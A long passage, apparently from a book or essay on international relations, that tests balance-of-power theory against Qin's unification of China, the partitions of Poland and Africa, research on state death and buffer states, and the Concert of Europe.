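Qin pursued what the historian Mark Edward Lewis calls a policy of "attacking not only territory but also people". It killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the losing states could not rebuild their armies. The best-known figures come from Sima Qian, who wrote his history of China around 100 BC. He reported that Qin took 240,000 heads from Han and Wei in 293 BC, and that its general had some 400,000 prisoners killed after defeating Zhao at Changping in 260 BC.

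These totals are hard to believe. One modern estimate puts the population of all the warring states at about 20 million. If Zhao had a seventh of that, 400,000 deaths would have been roughly half of its adult men, and supplying so large an army would have been extremely difficult. Qin rewarded soldiers for the heads they took, so it had a reason to count the dead, but its officers had a reason to exaggerate. Sima Qian also served the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin and stood to benefit from Qin's reputation for cruelty. Archaeologists have found a pit near Changping containing the remains of more than a hundred people, which is evidence that people were killed there but doesn't show how many.

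Civilians suffered in ways that ancient figures don't measure. In the last wars, states close to defeat mobilised women and teenagers as well as men. Qin relied on its own subjects' taxes, labour and military service to win its wars, and the burden on them grew after 221 BC because the First Emperor kept expanding the empire. Rebellions broke out soon after he died, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC. But the old system of states did not return. The Han dynasty used Qin's administrative structure to rebuild the empire, and although China later broke apart several times, its rulers repeatedly reunited it.

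### Why Europe did not go the same way

For much of the early modern period, ambitious European rulers paid for their wars in ways that left them weaker. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Mercenaries were expensive and mutinied when their pay stopped, as it often did. Lenders demanded control of future taxes as security, so each loan reduced the revenue available for the next war. Men who had bought their offices pocketed public money and were hard to remove. Hui calls these measures self-weakening expedients and argues that they produced a "balance of relative weaknesses", in which even the strongest states struggled to win decisively or to hold what they took.

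European rulers were also less ruthless to one another than Qin was to its rivals. They deceived and even assassinated their rivals, but they did not massacre defeated armies, partly because a ruler who relied on allies might later need an enemy as an ally. When Napoleon invaded Russia with 600,000 men in 1812, his allies supplied half the troops, so he was vulnerable to their defection. King Zheng raised an army of the same size to conquer Chu from Qin's population alone, although France may have had more people than all the warring states combined.

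The contrast has other possible explanations. Europe's mountains and seas may have obstructed conquest, but China's mountains and great rivers had been enough to let independent states form. Some scholars credit Qin's victory to weapons that favoured the attacker, but Hui finds it implausible that bronze and iron weapons helped conquerors more than artillery did in Europe. She also rejects the idea that Chinese states were too alike in culture to stay separate, since European states shared a civilisation too.

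Her explanation of what Qin had and early modern conquerors lacked is persuasive, but it rests mainly on two systems that differed in many ways. Because Qin combined reform with ruthlessness, she can't separate their effects. She also holds that nobody could have predicted either outcome, so her theory is more useful for explaining past conquests than for predicting when the next one will succeed.

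### Eight systems outside modern Europe

The balance of power might still be the rule if China were the only exception. Nine scholars, including Hui, tested the theory more widely in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), which draws on eight case studies. The companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the method and cases in detail. The cases run from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century AD, and include Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China, and the Americas before and after Columbus. The editors left out modern Europe because scholars had devised the theory to explain it, so European evidence could not show that the theory held anywhere else.

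The project tested whether rivalry prevents hegemony, not whether it keeps the peace. The editors counted a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. By this rule the Roman world was hierarchical even though Rome had independent neighbours, including the Parthian Empire. The rule does not require a hegemon to dominate every other state, and a realist could reply that Rome and Parthia balanced each other. The editors answer that if a few unconquered neighbours made a system anarchic, no empire in history would count against balance-of-power theory.

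The editors counted a state as balancing only if it acted to stop a potential hegemon, though copying the leader's methods was enough. They classed joining the strongest power against a local rival as bandwagoning. This definition of balancing is strict, but where hegemony had emerged, they also asked whether rivals had tried to balance and been overwhelmed by something else.

Hegemony emerged "over and over again", and the editors concluded that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much conventional thinking about the balance of power. Weaker states sometimes survived under a hegemon. Korea and Vietnam accepted a subordinate rank under the Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, but continued to exist. The political scientist David Kang, who wrote the chapter on East Asia, attributed the stability of that order to trade and ideas about China's place in the world as well as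 to China's size. The people of a small state could be safer under one dominant power than the people of Zhao were among seven rival states.

When balancing fails, much of the reason is states' own incentives. Resisting a conqueror benefits even states that don't help, which encourages buck-passing. Distant states can wait, nearby ones may find it safer to submit, and the conqueror can reward those that stay out. States also don't always know which power will be the most dangerous in twenty years. Copying a successful rival's reforms would help, but nobles, officials and others who profit from the old arrangements resist them.

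Conquest makes an empire stronger and harder to stop only if it can tax and govern its new provinces. Otherwise, it has to use its strength to hold them down. People with a strong local identity are also more likely to rebel, which makes them harder to rule.

The size of the system matters too. As an empire expands, it meets peoples who were outside the rivalry, and they may form states to resist it. In modern Europe, powers on the edge, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance. The Chinese system had no comparable outside power to rescue Zhao. Geography, by contrast, had no consistent effect in these cases. The Aegean hampered Persia's advance into Greece, but Rome moved its armies easily across the whole Mediterranean.

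Eight cases can show that balance is not a universal tendency, but not how often it prevails. They are also not entirely independent of one another. Two chapters cover the rise of Rome, and Hui wrote the one on China.

### Land powers and sea powers since 1495

Europe remains the strongest evidence for the theory. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), Levy and Thompson observed that scholars had rarely tested systematically whether states balance against concentrations of power. They examined five centuries of great-power coalitions, mainly by comparing the leading state's share of the system's military strength with whether other great powers allied against it.

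Whether rivals balanced against the leading state depended on how far ahead it was. Levy and Thompson reported in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. This makes sense if alliances are burdensome, because governments will not take one on until the danger is serious. A small state can therefore expect little protection from the balance of power when its neighbour is merely the strongest in the region.

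The record at sea was almost the reverse. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson found that, in the global maritime system, higher concentrations of power went with fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. The great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger numbers. Levy and Thompson argued that a sea power such as nineteenth-century Britain mainly wants access to markets, whereas a dominant land power can take its neighbours' territory. A large navy can blockade a country or seize its colonies, but it can't occupy Paris or Vienna without a large army.

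A study of alliances among great powers covers only the fears of states strong enough to join them. Britain's naval dominance did not make Indians or the Chinese feel safe. The pattern is therefore evidence that other great powers have tolerated a leading sea power, but not that weaker peoples had nothing to fear from it.

The European result is also limited to whether coalitions formed, while the eight-case project was mainly about whether hegemony followed. A coalition may form and lose, as several did against Qin, or a conqueror may fail for other reasons, as European rulers did when they ran out of money. Europe has seen perhaps five or six serious bids for dominance since 1495, so the many years of data contain few independent tests. Levy and Thompson apply the theory only to Europe and "perhaps to some other autonomous continental systems". The Chinese system was continental and largely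 self-contained, so Qin's conquest of it is the clearest reason to keep that qualification.

Another difficulty is that states do not divide permanently into land powers and sea powers. *Sea Powers, Continental Powers, and Balancing Theory* (2011) contains David Blagden's challenge to their article and their reply. The classification matters most for the United States, which is protected by two oceans and has the world's most powerful navy, but has also kept large armies in Europe and Asia and used ground forces to overthrow governments. Its rivals may see it mainly as a distant trading power or as an army on their borders, depending partly on where they are.

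### The missing coalition against the United States

After 1991 the United States had a greater lead over other states than any earlier power in modern history. Waltz expected other powers to balance against it, and in 2000 he called the situation "unnatural". France's foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power. But France stayed in NATO, and no great powers formed a military coalition against the United States in the years that followed.

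Some realists replied that balancing was taking milder forms. When France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations in 2003, they tried to make American policy harder to carry out without forming a military alliance. Scholars called this soft balancing. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that it was no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. It would not meet Kaufman and colleagues' standard for balancing either, because it did nothing to match American military strength. If every disagreement with the strongest state counted as balancing, the theory could never be disproved.

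A simpler explanation is that the other powers did not think the United States threatened their survival. It wanted bases, markets and influence, and it sometimes overthrew weak governments, but it did not try to annex France or Japan. Russia and China also had nuclear weapons, which protected them from invasion without help from allies. This explanation fits Walt's argument about threats and the record at sea. Levy and Thompson did not find the missing coalition puzzling, because they argue that balance-of-power theory properly applies to continental systems, and the United States leads a maritime one.

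Wohlforth's explanation depends more on power itself. He argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for anyone to assemble a coalition that could match it, and that an alliance of weaker states does not act like a single great power. Qin's rivals faced a similar calculation after 257 BC, but Qin's superiority came at the end of a long conquest, when they had an overwhelming motive to resist and no hope of success. In the 1990s, other states had little motive to oppose the United States and, on Wohlforth's account, no way to match it, so the absence of a coalition can't by itself show which explanation is right.

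Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that American preponderance can last if Washington stays militarily engaged abroad and accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. This strategy will often involve the United States in wars. On this view, other powers show restraint partly because of American policy, and trying to hold back China's economy would remove one of their reasons for it. Even if the strategy keeps peace between the great powers, smaller countries suffer in the wars.

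These explanations lead to different expectations about China. If American strength prevented balancing, a richer China should balance as the gap narrows. If the lack of a threat prevented it, China should balance mainly where American forces come close to what it considers its own territory, such as around Taiwan. China has built up its forces quickly and concentrated on its own region, which is consistent with both explanations. But a country whose economy has grown so much might have expanded its military even without a hegemon to resist.

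Scholars also disagree about whether a coalition against the United States is still missing. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth maintain that the United States remains the only leading power. A reply published by the Cato Institute grants that the United States can balance against any one country more easily than that country can balance against it, but argues that the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity, and that Washington's own behaviour shows it is under growing pressure from its rivals. But this sets a very low threshold, because a great power nearly always faces some resistance. Qin faced eight alliances and still conquered all its rivals.

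Russia and China have drawn closer since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Chinese trade has helped Russia withstand Western sanctions, but by the mid-2020s the two had not promised to defend each other. Among their neighbours, Finland and Sweden joined NATO after the invasion, and Japan increased its military spending while keeping its American alliance. Realists can explain this much more easily if states balance against nearby land powers that threaten their territory than if they balance against whichever state is strongest.

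## The partitions of Poland and Africa

Great powers can keep a balance among themselves without fighting if they find someone else's land to share. Eighteenth-century diplomats called this compensation. When one power gained territory, the others claimed an equal gain, usually from a third party, so that none pulled ahead. The most thorough case was Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided in 1772, 1793 and 1795 until nothing was left.

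### How Poland paid for a war in the Balkans

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe but one of the worst defended, with little revenue and a small army. Its nobles elected the king, and any single deputy could block a law and dissolve the parliament, the Sejm. A foreign ambassador therefore needed to bribe only one deputy to stop a reform. In 1764, Russia and Prussia agreed to prevent any change to this constitution.

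In 1768 Polish nobles rebelled against Russian interference, and the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia. By the end of 1770 Russian armies had occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, in what are now Moldova and Romania, and a Russian fleet had destroyed the Ottoman navy at Chesme. Austria did not want Russia on the lower Danube, and in 1771 it secretly promised to help the Ottomans recover their losses. Frederick II of Prussia was Russia's ally and was already paying subsidies towards its war, so he risked having to fight Austria over provinces he did not want.

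Frederick proposed that Russia give up Moldavia and Wallachia and take Polish land instead, while Prussia and Austria took equivalent shares. The three powers signed the treaties in August 1772. Poland had not fought in the war as a state, but its land provided the gains that allowed the others to settle. In an extract from his memoirs published by Fordham University, Frederick wrote that he would have been stupid not to profit from the war and that he "seized opportunity by the forelock".

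Modern estimates of what each power took in the three partitions are as follows.

| Partition | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92,000 km², 1.3 million people | 36,000 km², 0.6 million people | 83,000 km², 2.65 million people |
| 1793 | 250,000 km², 3 million people | 58,000 km², 1 million people | nothing |
| 1795 | 120,000 km², 1.2 million people | 55,000 km², 1 million people | 47,000 km², 1.2 million people |

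The shares of 1772 were equal only in a loose sense. Russia took the most land, Austria gained the most people, and Prussia gained the least of both. But Prussia's share joined its isolated eastern province to the rest of the kingdom and gave it control of the lower Vistula, the main route for Polish grain exports, which it then taxed heavily. The powers also faced Morgenthau's problem of measuring power, since they had to agree on how to weigh population against control of a river.

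The three governments also wanted Poland's consent. The Sejm met in 1773, while their troops were in the country, to approve the loss of nearly a third of Poland's territory. One deputy, Tadeusz Rejtan, threw himself down in a doorway to stop the others from leaving to complete the approval, but the Sejm ratified the treaties.

### The end of the Polish state

The first partition persuaded many Poles that they had to reform. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the single-deputy veto and made the throne hereditary. The constitution's supporters hoped that a stronger government would make Poland worth having as an ally, or essential in Niou and Ordeshook's sense. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790, when it wanted a partner against Russia and Austria.

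Russia invaded in 1792, in support of Polish magnates who opposed the constitution. Prussia refused to honour the alliance and joined Russia in the second partition the following January. Austria took no Polish land in 1793 because it hoped to exchange its possessions in the Netherlands for Bavaria, but the exchange never happened. Tadeusz Kościuszko, a veteran of the American War of Independence, led an uprising in 1794, and Russian soldiers killed thousands of civilians when they stormed the Warsaw suburb of Praga. The three powers divided the rest of the country in 1795. Two years later they agreed never to use the name Kingdom of Poland again.

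Reform may have hastened Poland's destruction. A Poland that could tax and raise troops would have been harder to partition a decade later, so its neighbours had the usual motive for preventive war. Each partition also created new claims. Austria, which received no land in 1793, expected a share in 1795.

### Burke's objection

The *Annual Register*, a British yearly review of events, called the partition of 1772 "the first great breach in the modern political system of Europe". This judgement is usually attributed to Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician who founded the *Register* with its publishers, but his authorship is uncertain. Hanczewski notes that Burke was its only author until 1764, and *Sur la décadence et la renaissance de la Pologne au XVIIIe siècle*, a French work on the *Register*'s coverage of Poland, puts a question mark after his name. Before 1772 the *Register* had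 repeatedly claimed that life in Poland was so unbearable that people there would prefer even foreign rule.

Burke's own opinions are better documented. In a private letter of 1774, he called Poland only a breakfast for the powers and asked where they would dine. *Polish Whigs on the Moon* (Scott, 2023) recounts that he welcomed the constitution of 1791 as a reform that strengthened the king without spilling a drop of blood. By June 1793, with Britain at war with revolutionary France, he was much cooler, and he told Parliament that, as far as Britain was concerned, Poland might as well be on the moon. Britain and France had both disliked the partition of 1772 but had done nothing to stop it.

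The *Register* objected to the partition on balance-of-power grounds. Poland had separated Russia from Germany, and without it Russia would border Prussia and Austria directly. In 1806 the German writer Friedrich von Gentz went further. He thought the partition was worse than an ordinary conquest because the powers had used the language and methods of the balance to destroy a state that the balance was supposed to protect.

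Others have regarded partition as an application of the balance of power. Paul Schroeder, in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), treated compensation as one of the normal rules of eighteenth-century politics, and he thought those rules made war more likely. Much of this dispute depends on whether a writer uses "balance of power" to mean a distribution of power among the strongest states, which the three powers preserved, or a policy of keeping every state independent, which they abandoned.

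Historians also quarrelled for a long time over who was to blame. The Prussian historian Heinrich von Sybel admitted that parts of Prussia's conduct amounted to "utter perfidy" but defended them as necessary to the German state. Eversley (1915), in *The Partitions of Poland*, rejected this defence, along with Thomas Carlyle's account of Frederick's part in the partition of 1772. Necessity is a weak defence for 1772, because Frederick had wanted the land between his provinces for decades.

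The partitions kept the peace among the three powers for a short time. Austria and Russia did not go to war over the Danube, but Prussia and Austria fought over Bavaria in 1778. Between 1793 and 1795, Poland drew Prussian troops and attention away from the war against France, and Prussia made a separate peace with the French in April 1795. Dividing Poland therefore weakened the coalition against France, which came closer than any other state to dominating Europe over the next twenty years.

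### What the Berlin Conference decided

A century later, European governments divided a much larger area with less fighting among themselves. In 1880 they ruled only small parts of Africa, mostly near the coasts and in the far north and south. By 1914 they claimed all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. The Berlin Conference, which the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck hosted from November 1884 to February 1885, had a narrower purpose than dividing the continent, although people often say that the governments drew the map there.

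The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 met mainly because several powers were competing for the mouth of the Congo. The United States, the Ottoman Empire and twelve other European states took part. No African government had a seat, and the powers dismissed a request from the Sultan of Zanzibar to attend. The delegates agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and the Niger. They also agreed that a state claiming new territory on the African coast had to notify the others and, unless it was only declaring a protectorate, establish some real authority there. They promised to protect Africans' welfare and help suppress the slave trade, but provided no means of enforcing this.

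Governments, rather than the delegates, divided the interior over the next two decades through bilateral treaties, often by exchanging claims. In 1890 Germany gave up its claims in Zanzibar and parts of East Africa in exchange for Britain's North Sea island of Heligoland. In 1911 Germany accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for some 275,000 square kilometres of French territory in equatorial Africa. These exchanges were compensation as Frederick had practised it, although historians disagree about how much of the scramble for Africa came from fear of rivals and how much from trade, prestige or officers acting without orders.

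Alongside the conference, the powers recognised a private association controlled by King Leopold II of Belgium as the government of most of the Congo basin. He received an area more than seventy times the size of Belgium largely because he was too weak to threaten the other powers. Britain preferred him to France, and France had secured the first option to buy the territory if he sold it.

Leopold's officials forced people to collect ivory and rubber, took women hostage to make their husbands work, and used an army that burned villages and cut off hands. Nobody counted the population before 1885, so estimates of the deaths vary widely. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild estimated that the population fell by about ten million between 1880 and 1920. He relied partly on a 1919 Belgian commission, which thought the population had halved, and on a 1920s census that found about ten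 million people. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson worked backwards from colonial censuses and estimated a fall of roughly one to five million. These figures include killings, deaths from disease and hunger, and children never born. After a long campaign by missionaries, journalists and a British consul, the Belgian state took over the colony in 1908. Rivalry among the powers had helped Leopold acquire it and did little to restrain him for more than twenty years.

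### Peace among the colonisers

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, found that European states conquered no territory from one another's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914, a change from the eighteenth century. Goettlich uses Kalevi Holsti's data, in which competition over colonies was a cause of 4 of the 29 wars between European powers from 1715 to 1814, and of none of the 18 in the following century.

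Goettlich attributes the change mainly to law and shared beliefs. European governments regarded one another as civilised and therefore entitled to secure boundaries, and they denied that status to the people they conquered. They fought over land inside Europe, where nationalists demanded borders that matched nations, but few thought colonies contained nations. In September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener killed some ten thousand Sudanese at Omdurman. About two weeks later, Kitchener's force met a much smaller French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand at Fashoda on the upper Nile. The two commanders were courteous and drank whisky together, and France later withdrew.

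Goettlich's finding covers only European states, so it leaves out the United States, which took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. A realist could also explain it more simply by saying that the colonisers had little reason to fight each other while there was still land to divide. The 1911 Morocco crisis is some evidence for this, because by then Germany could get compensation only from land that France already held.

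### How often states die

Waltz wrote that few states die, especially compared with firms. If he was right, Poland's fate was rare. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) made the first systematic study of the question. She defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. By this definition, a country can die through annexation, a long occupation or a voluntary merger, and it can die without its borders changing. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths.

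According to Knowt's student notes on *State Death in the International System*, 50 of the 202 states that existed at some time after 1816 died, 35 of them violently. Most of these deaths came between 1816 and 1945, when a state disappeared every three years on average. About a quarter of the states of that period died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, as Poland did in 1918.

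These figures are compatible with Waltz's remark over a single year. Fazal notes that there were then about a third as many states as there are now. One death every three years among roughly 65 states is a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, which is lower than most firms face. But a state that faced the same risk for a century would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. Waltz was mostly interested in the great powers, and their survival is weak evidence about the risk to a country like Poland.

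Even this count probably understates the danger. Fazal's list includes only states with at least 500,000 people and some diplomatic recognition, so it omits many of the African and Asian states that Europeans destroyed. She notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, a slight that often came before invasion. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths have compiled a longer list of non-Western states. According to a review of their book *Before Colonization* in the *Asian Review of Books*, the number of states declined from their starting point of 1816 to 1820.

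### Why buffer states are in danger

A buffer state lies between two rivals. Both might prefer it to stay independent, but each fears that the other will seize it and gain land, resources and a better position from which to attack. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. This is Fearon's commitment problem applied to a third state.

Fazal tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how different conditions change the yearly risk of an event. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, and according to the notes on Knowt, their risk of violent death was about 2.4 times as high. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival. That is a problem for theories in which states survive by building their strength, although weak states may also survive because nobody wants their land.

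The main challenge to this result comes from *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012), which found that states in territorial disputes were at greater risk of death. A country might therefore be in danger because of what its neighbours claim rather than where it lies. Douglas Lemke later tested both explanations on a wider set of cases. As Gleditsch explains in a note on his book, Lemke included governments that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland, and rebels who keep a government out of part of its territory. Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) reports strong support for the danger of being a buffer and none for the argument about disputes. It also found that buffers were more likely to lose their wars.

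Poland fits this pattern only partly. By 1772 Russia already controlled much of Polish politics, and Prussia and Austria were worried about Russian gains elsewhere. Poland's location mattered because all three powers could reach its land when they needed something to trade.

### How Siam survived

Siam, now Thailand, is the best-known example of a buffer state that survived. In the late nineteenth century it lay between British Burma and Malaya to the west and south and French Indochina to the east. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, centralised the government and hired advisers from several European countries so that no single power controlled his administration. Belgium, another buffer, relied on the great powers' formal guarantee of its neutrality.

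Siam's most useful protection came from its neighbours' suspicion of each other. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the Chao Phraya river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong. Britain did not fight for those lands, but it wanted to keep the French border away from its richest possessions. In 1896 Britain and France agreed, without asking Siam to take part, that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the core of the kingdom, unless the other consented.

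Siam kept its independence by giving up more land. It ceded three provinces in western Cambodia to France in 1907 and its rights over four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, it survived but did not keep its resources. Thongchai Winichakul's *Siam Mapped* (1994) complicates the idea that Siam lost this land, since many of these places had paid tribute to more than one ruler and Bangkok had been competing with the Europeans to absorb them. The Lao and Malay rulers between Siam and the European powers fared worse than Siam did.

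The promise of 1896 is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals can't commit to sparing a buffer. Britain and France may have found the promise easier to make because Siam was far from London and Paris, whereas Poland bordered the home territory of all three powers that divided it.

### Why fewer states have died since 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. According to notes on Fazal's article, the yearly risk fell to about one-seventeenth of what it had been. In *State Death*, Fazal credits a norm against conquest, a shared standard of state behaviour that the United States promoted around the world. Governments wrote this norm into the UN Charter and the founding documents of regional organisations. She argues that some obeyed it because they had no claims on their neighbours' land, some because they feared punishment, and some because they thought that territorial disputes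 led to wars they did not want.

As evidence, Fazal notes that the Soviet Union installed a new government in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Realists can reply that installing a friendly government is often easier than ruling a new province. They would explain the decline in annexations by nuclear weapons, the division of the world between two superpowers and the difficulty of ruling a hostile population. Fazal grants that nuclear weapons, bipolarity and trade helped the norm against conquest take hold, but she and the realists disagree over whether the norm has had an effect of its own.

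Later studies have weakened the case for a norm against conquest. Altman, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), used new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than scholars had thought. Attackers increasingly chose small, thinly populated and undefended areas and hoped to avoid a war. Altman concluded that states had become reluctant to start wars but not to change borders. Lemke, in the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), could not reproduce the finding about the norm when he left out the developed world. This is a serious difficulty because small states in poorer regions had the most to gain from a universal rule.

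Fazal also acknowledges that rulers who no longer had to defend their borders could neglect their states, as Mobutu Sese Seko did in Zaire, and that neighbours who could not take land sometimes prolonged civil wars instead.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the attempt to absorb an entire recognised country. Fazal (2025) warns in *Conquests Are Back* that the norm against conquest is crumbling. Her argument implies that small states would be in more danger if other governments stopped punishing annexation, even if the distribution of power had not changed. Realists would instead expect the danger to depend on whether the United States still has the strength and the interest to stop annexation. Under either explanation, small states since 1945 have relied heavily on one dominant power that opposed annexation, which is a different kind of protection from a balance among rivals.

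## The Concert of Europe, 1815 to 1854

Between 1815 and 1854, the great powers of Europe fought no wars against one another, a longer peace than any they had managed in the eighteenth century. Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and, from 1818, France met repeatedly to settle disputes that might have led to war, a practice historians call the Concert of Europe. They still competed for influence and distrusted one another, and scholars disagree about whether their peace came from the balance of power or from something that had replaced it.

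### From war alliance to peace settlement

The Concert grew out of the coalition that defeated Napoleon. Five coalitions had fought France since 1792, and France broke each of them, often by beating one member and offering it separate terms, much as Qin had done. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, then fought him the next year with little help and lost about half its territory. The powers combined effectively only after Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Prussia joined Russia early in 1813, Austria followed that August, and Britain paid subsidies to all three. In the Treaty of Chaumont, signed in March 1814, each of the four promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. The allies entered Paris a few weeks later. Rivalry stopped France from dominating Europe, but it took more than twenty years and millions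 of deaths, and Napoleon's mistake in invading Russia helped.

The victors redrew the map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna, which met from September 1814 to June 1815. They meant to make the major decisions among themselves. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted the Duchy of Warsaw, a state that Napoleon had made mainly from the Prussian and Austrian shares of Poland. In return he backed Prussia's claim to all of Saxony, whose king had been slow to abandon Napoleon. Austria and Britain opposed both demands. According to the French delegate, Talleyrand, Alexander replied, "I have two hundred thousand men in the Duchy of Warsaw", and challenged the others to drive him out.

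By December, Austria and Britain had given up on Poland, but they held firm on Saxony. On 3 January 1815 they signed a secret treaty with France, which both had been fighting nine months earlier. Alexander already had most of what he wanted and would not risk a war for Prussia, so he joined them in pressing it to accept a compromise. Prussia received about half of Saxony and, as compensation, land along the Rhine. The powers' representatives told the Saxon king that they wanted his consent, not his opinion. Balancing had restrained Prussia, one of the weaker great powers, but barely affected Russia, the strongest on land.

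The rest of the settlement put a ring of medium-sized states around France. The former Austrian Netherlands, now Belgium, joined the Dutch provinces in one kingdom, the powers guaranteed Swiss neutrality, and Sardinia-Piedmont, in north-western Italy, gained territory. Germany had more than 350 states before Napoleon, and the Congress kept only 38, in a loose German Confederation that Austria and Prussia led together. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, explains why larger buffers were safer. A larger state can hold out longer, and because its conquest changes the distribution of power more abruptly, other powers have a stronger reason to rescue it.

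Napoleon escaped from exile and ruled France again for about a hundred days in 1815, until the allies defeated him at Waterloo. They imposed somewhat harsher terms, including an indemnity of 700 million francs and an army of occupation. But they left France most of its territory because, as the Duke of Wellington argued, a France stripped of too much would only wait for a chance to take it back. The occupying troops left early, in 1818, when a congress at Aix-la-Chapelle admitted France to the great powers' alliance. At the same congress, the four victors renewed their own alliance against France and told the French government so in confidence.

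### Three working rules

The Concert had no permanent organisation and no written constitution. The sixth article of the victors' alliance of November 1815 provided for future meetings to promote peace and prosperity. The encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* calls this clause "little more than a pious exhortation". Historians have inferred its rules mostly from what the powers did.

The Concert's first rule was to consult. European governments had held only a handful of congresses between 1648 and 1815, but, according to *Peace and Conflict in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)*, they afterwards called conferences on almost every issue that troubled them. Consultation did not bind anyone to act. In 1818 British diplomats wrote in a memorandum that any state could act against a breach of the treaties but that none was obliged to. The Concert therefore differed from collective security, under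 which every member must resist any aggressor.

The second rule was that no power should use a crisis for its own gain. When Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, feared that Russian intervention would lead to "a new Partition, a repetition of Poland!" Alexander held back, but his successor, Nicholas I, was less patient. Britain, France and Russia agreed in 1827 to impose a settlement, and each renounced any new territory, exclusive influence or commercial advantage. Their fleets destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian navies at Navarino that October, mostly by accident, and Russia went to war with the Ottomans the next year. Russia won and took some land on the Black Sea, but it left the Sultan on his throne. The three powers made Greece independent and agreed not to choose its king from their own ruling families.

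The great powers also tried not to humiliate one another. France broke with the others in 1840 by supporting Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against the Sultan. The other four signed an agreement without France, which mobilised nearly half a million soldiers in response. But King Louis-Philippe did not want war, and he replaced his combative chief minister. Once France had backed down under their threat, the other powers brought it back in through a new convention on the Turkish straits in 1841. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, credits Austria and Prussia with helping France to retreat with honour, while Slantchev thinks the convention could not hide a disaster for French policy.

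### Belgian independence

In 1830 a revolt in Belgium tested these rules in a place that several powers cared about. Many Belgians disliked the government of the Dutch king, William I. A revolution in Paris brought Louis-Philippe to the throne in July, crowds rose in Brussels in August, and Belgian leaders declared independence in October.

Russia, Prussia and France each had the means or the motive to turn the Belgian revolt into a wider war. Nicholas I saw it as an attack on a fellow monarch and mobilised troops, but they could reach Belgium only through Prussia. Prussia had an army on the Rhine and could have intervened for William, but France warned that it would resist, and Prussia was unwilling to fight without allies. In late November the Poles rose against Nicholas, and he needed his army to suppress them. France could have gained most from the Belgian revolt, since many Belgians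 looked to it for help, but its government knew that annexing much of Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe.

Representatives of the five powers met in London in November 1830, and Palmerston, who had just become British foreign secretary, soon took the lead. The powers accepted that the union of 1815 had failed. In January 1831 they promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any isolated advantage from the settlement, and they proposed that Belgium be permanently neutral. Neutrality gave Britain, Prussia and Austria a substitute for the barrier that the revolt had destroyed. It also suited France, which no longer had a hostile kingdom on its northern border.

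Enforcing the agreement took eight years. The Belgians offered their throne to Louis-Philippe's second son, but Louis-Philippe refused it for him because the other powers would have treated acceptance as a form of annexation. Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to Britain, became king in July 1831. William attacked in August, and a French army drove the Dutch out. The other powers approved the French intervention on condition that the troops leave afterwards. France sought a small border adjustment in return, but settled for the demolition of several forts when Britain objected. Late in 1832 the Dutch still held the Antwerp citadel, so the French besieged it while Britain helped to blockade Dutch ports. The French army went home within days of the garrison's surrender.

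William finally accepted the terms in the Treaty of London of 19 April 1839. It recognised Belgium as an independent and perpetually neutral state and divided Luxembourg and Limburg between Belgium and the Dutch king, although many people in both had supported the revolt. The five powers guaranteed these terms, but the treaty did not specify what each must do if another guarantor broke them. To fill this gap when France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a separate treaty with each, promising to join forces with it if the other invaded Belgium. The guarantee held until Germany broke it in 1914.

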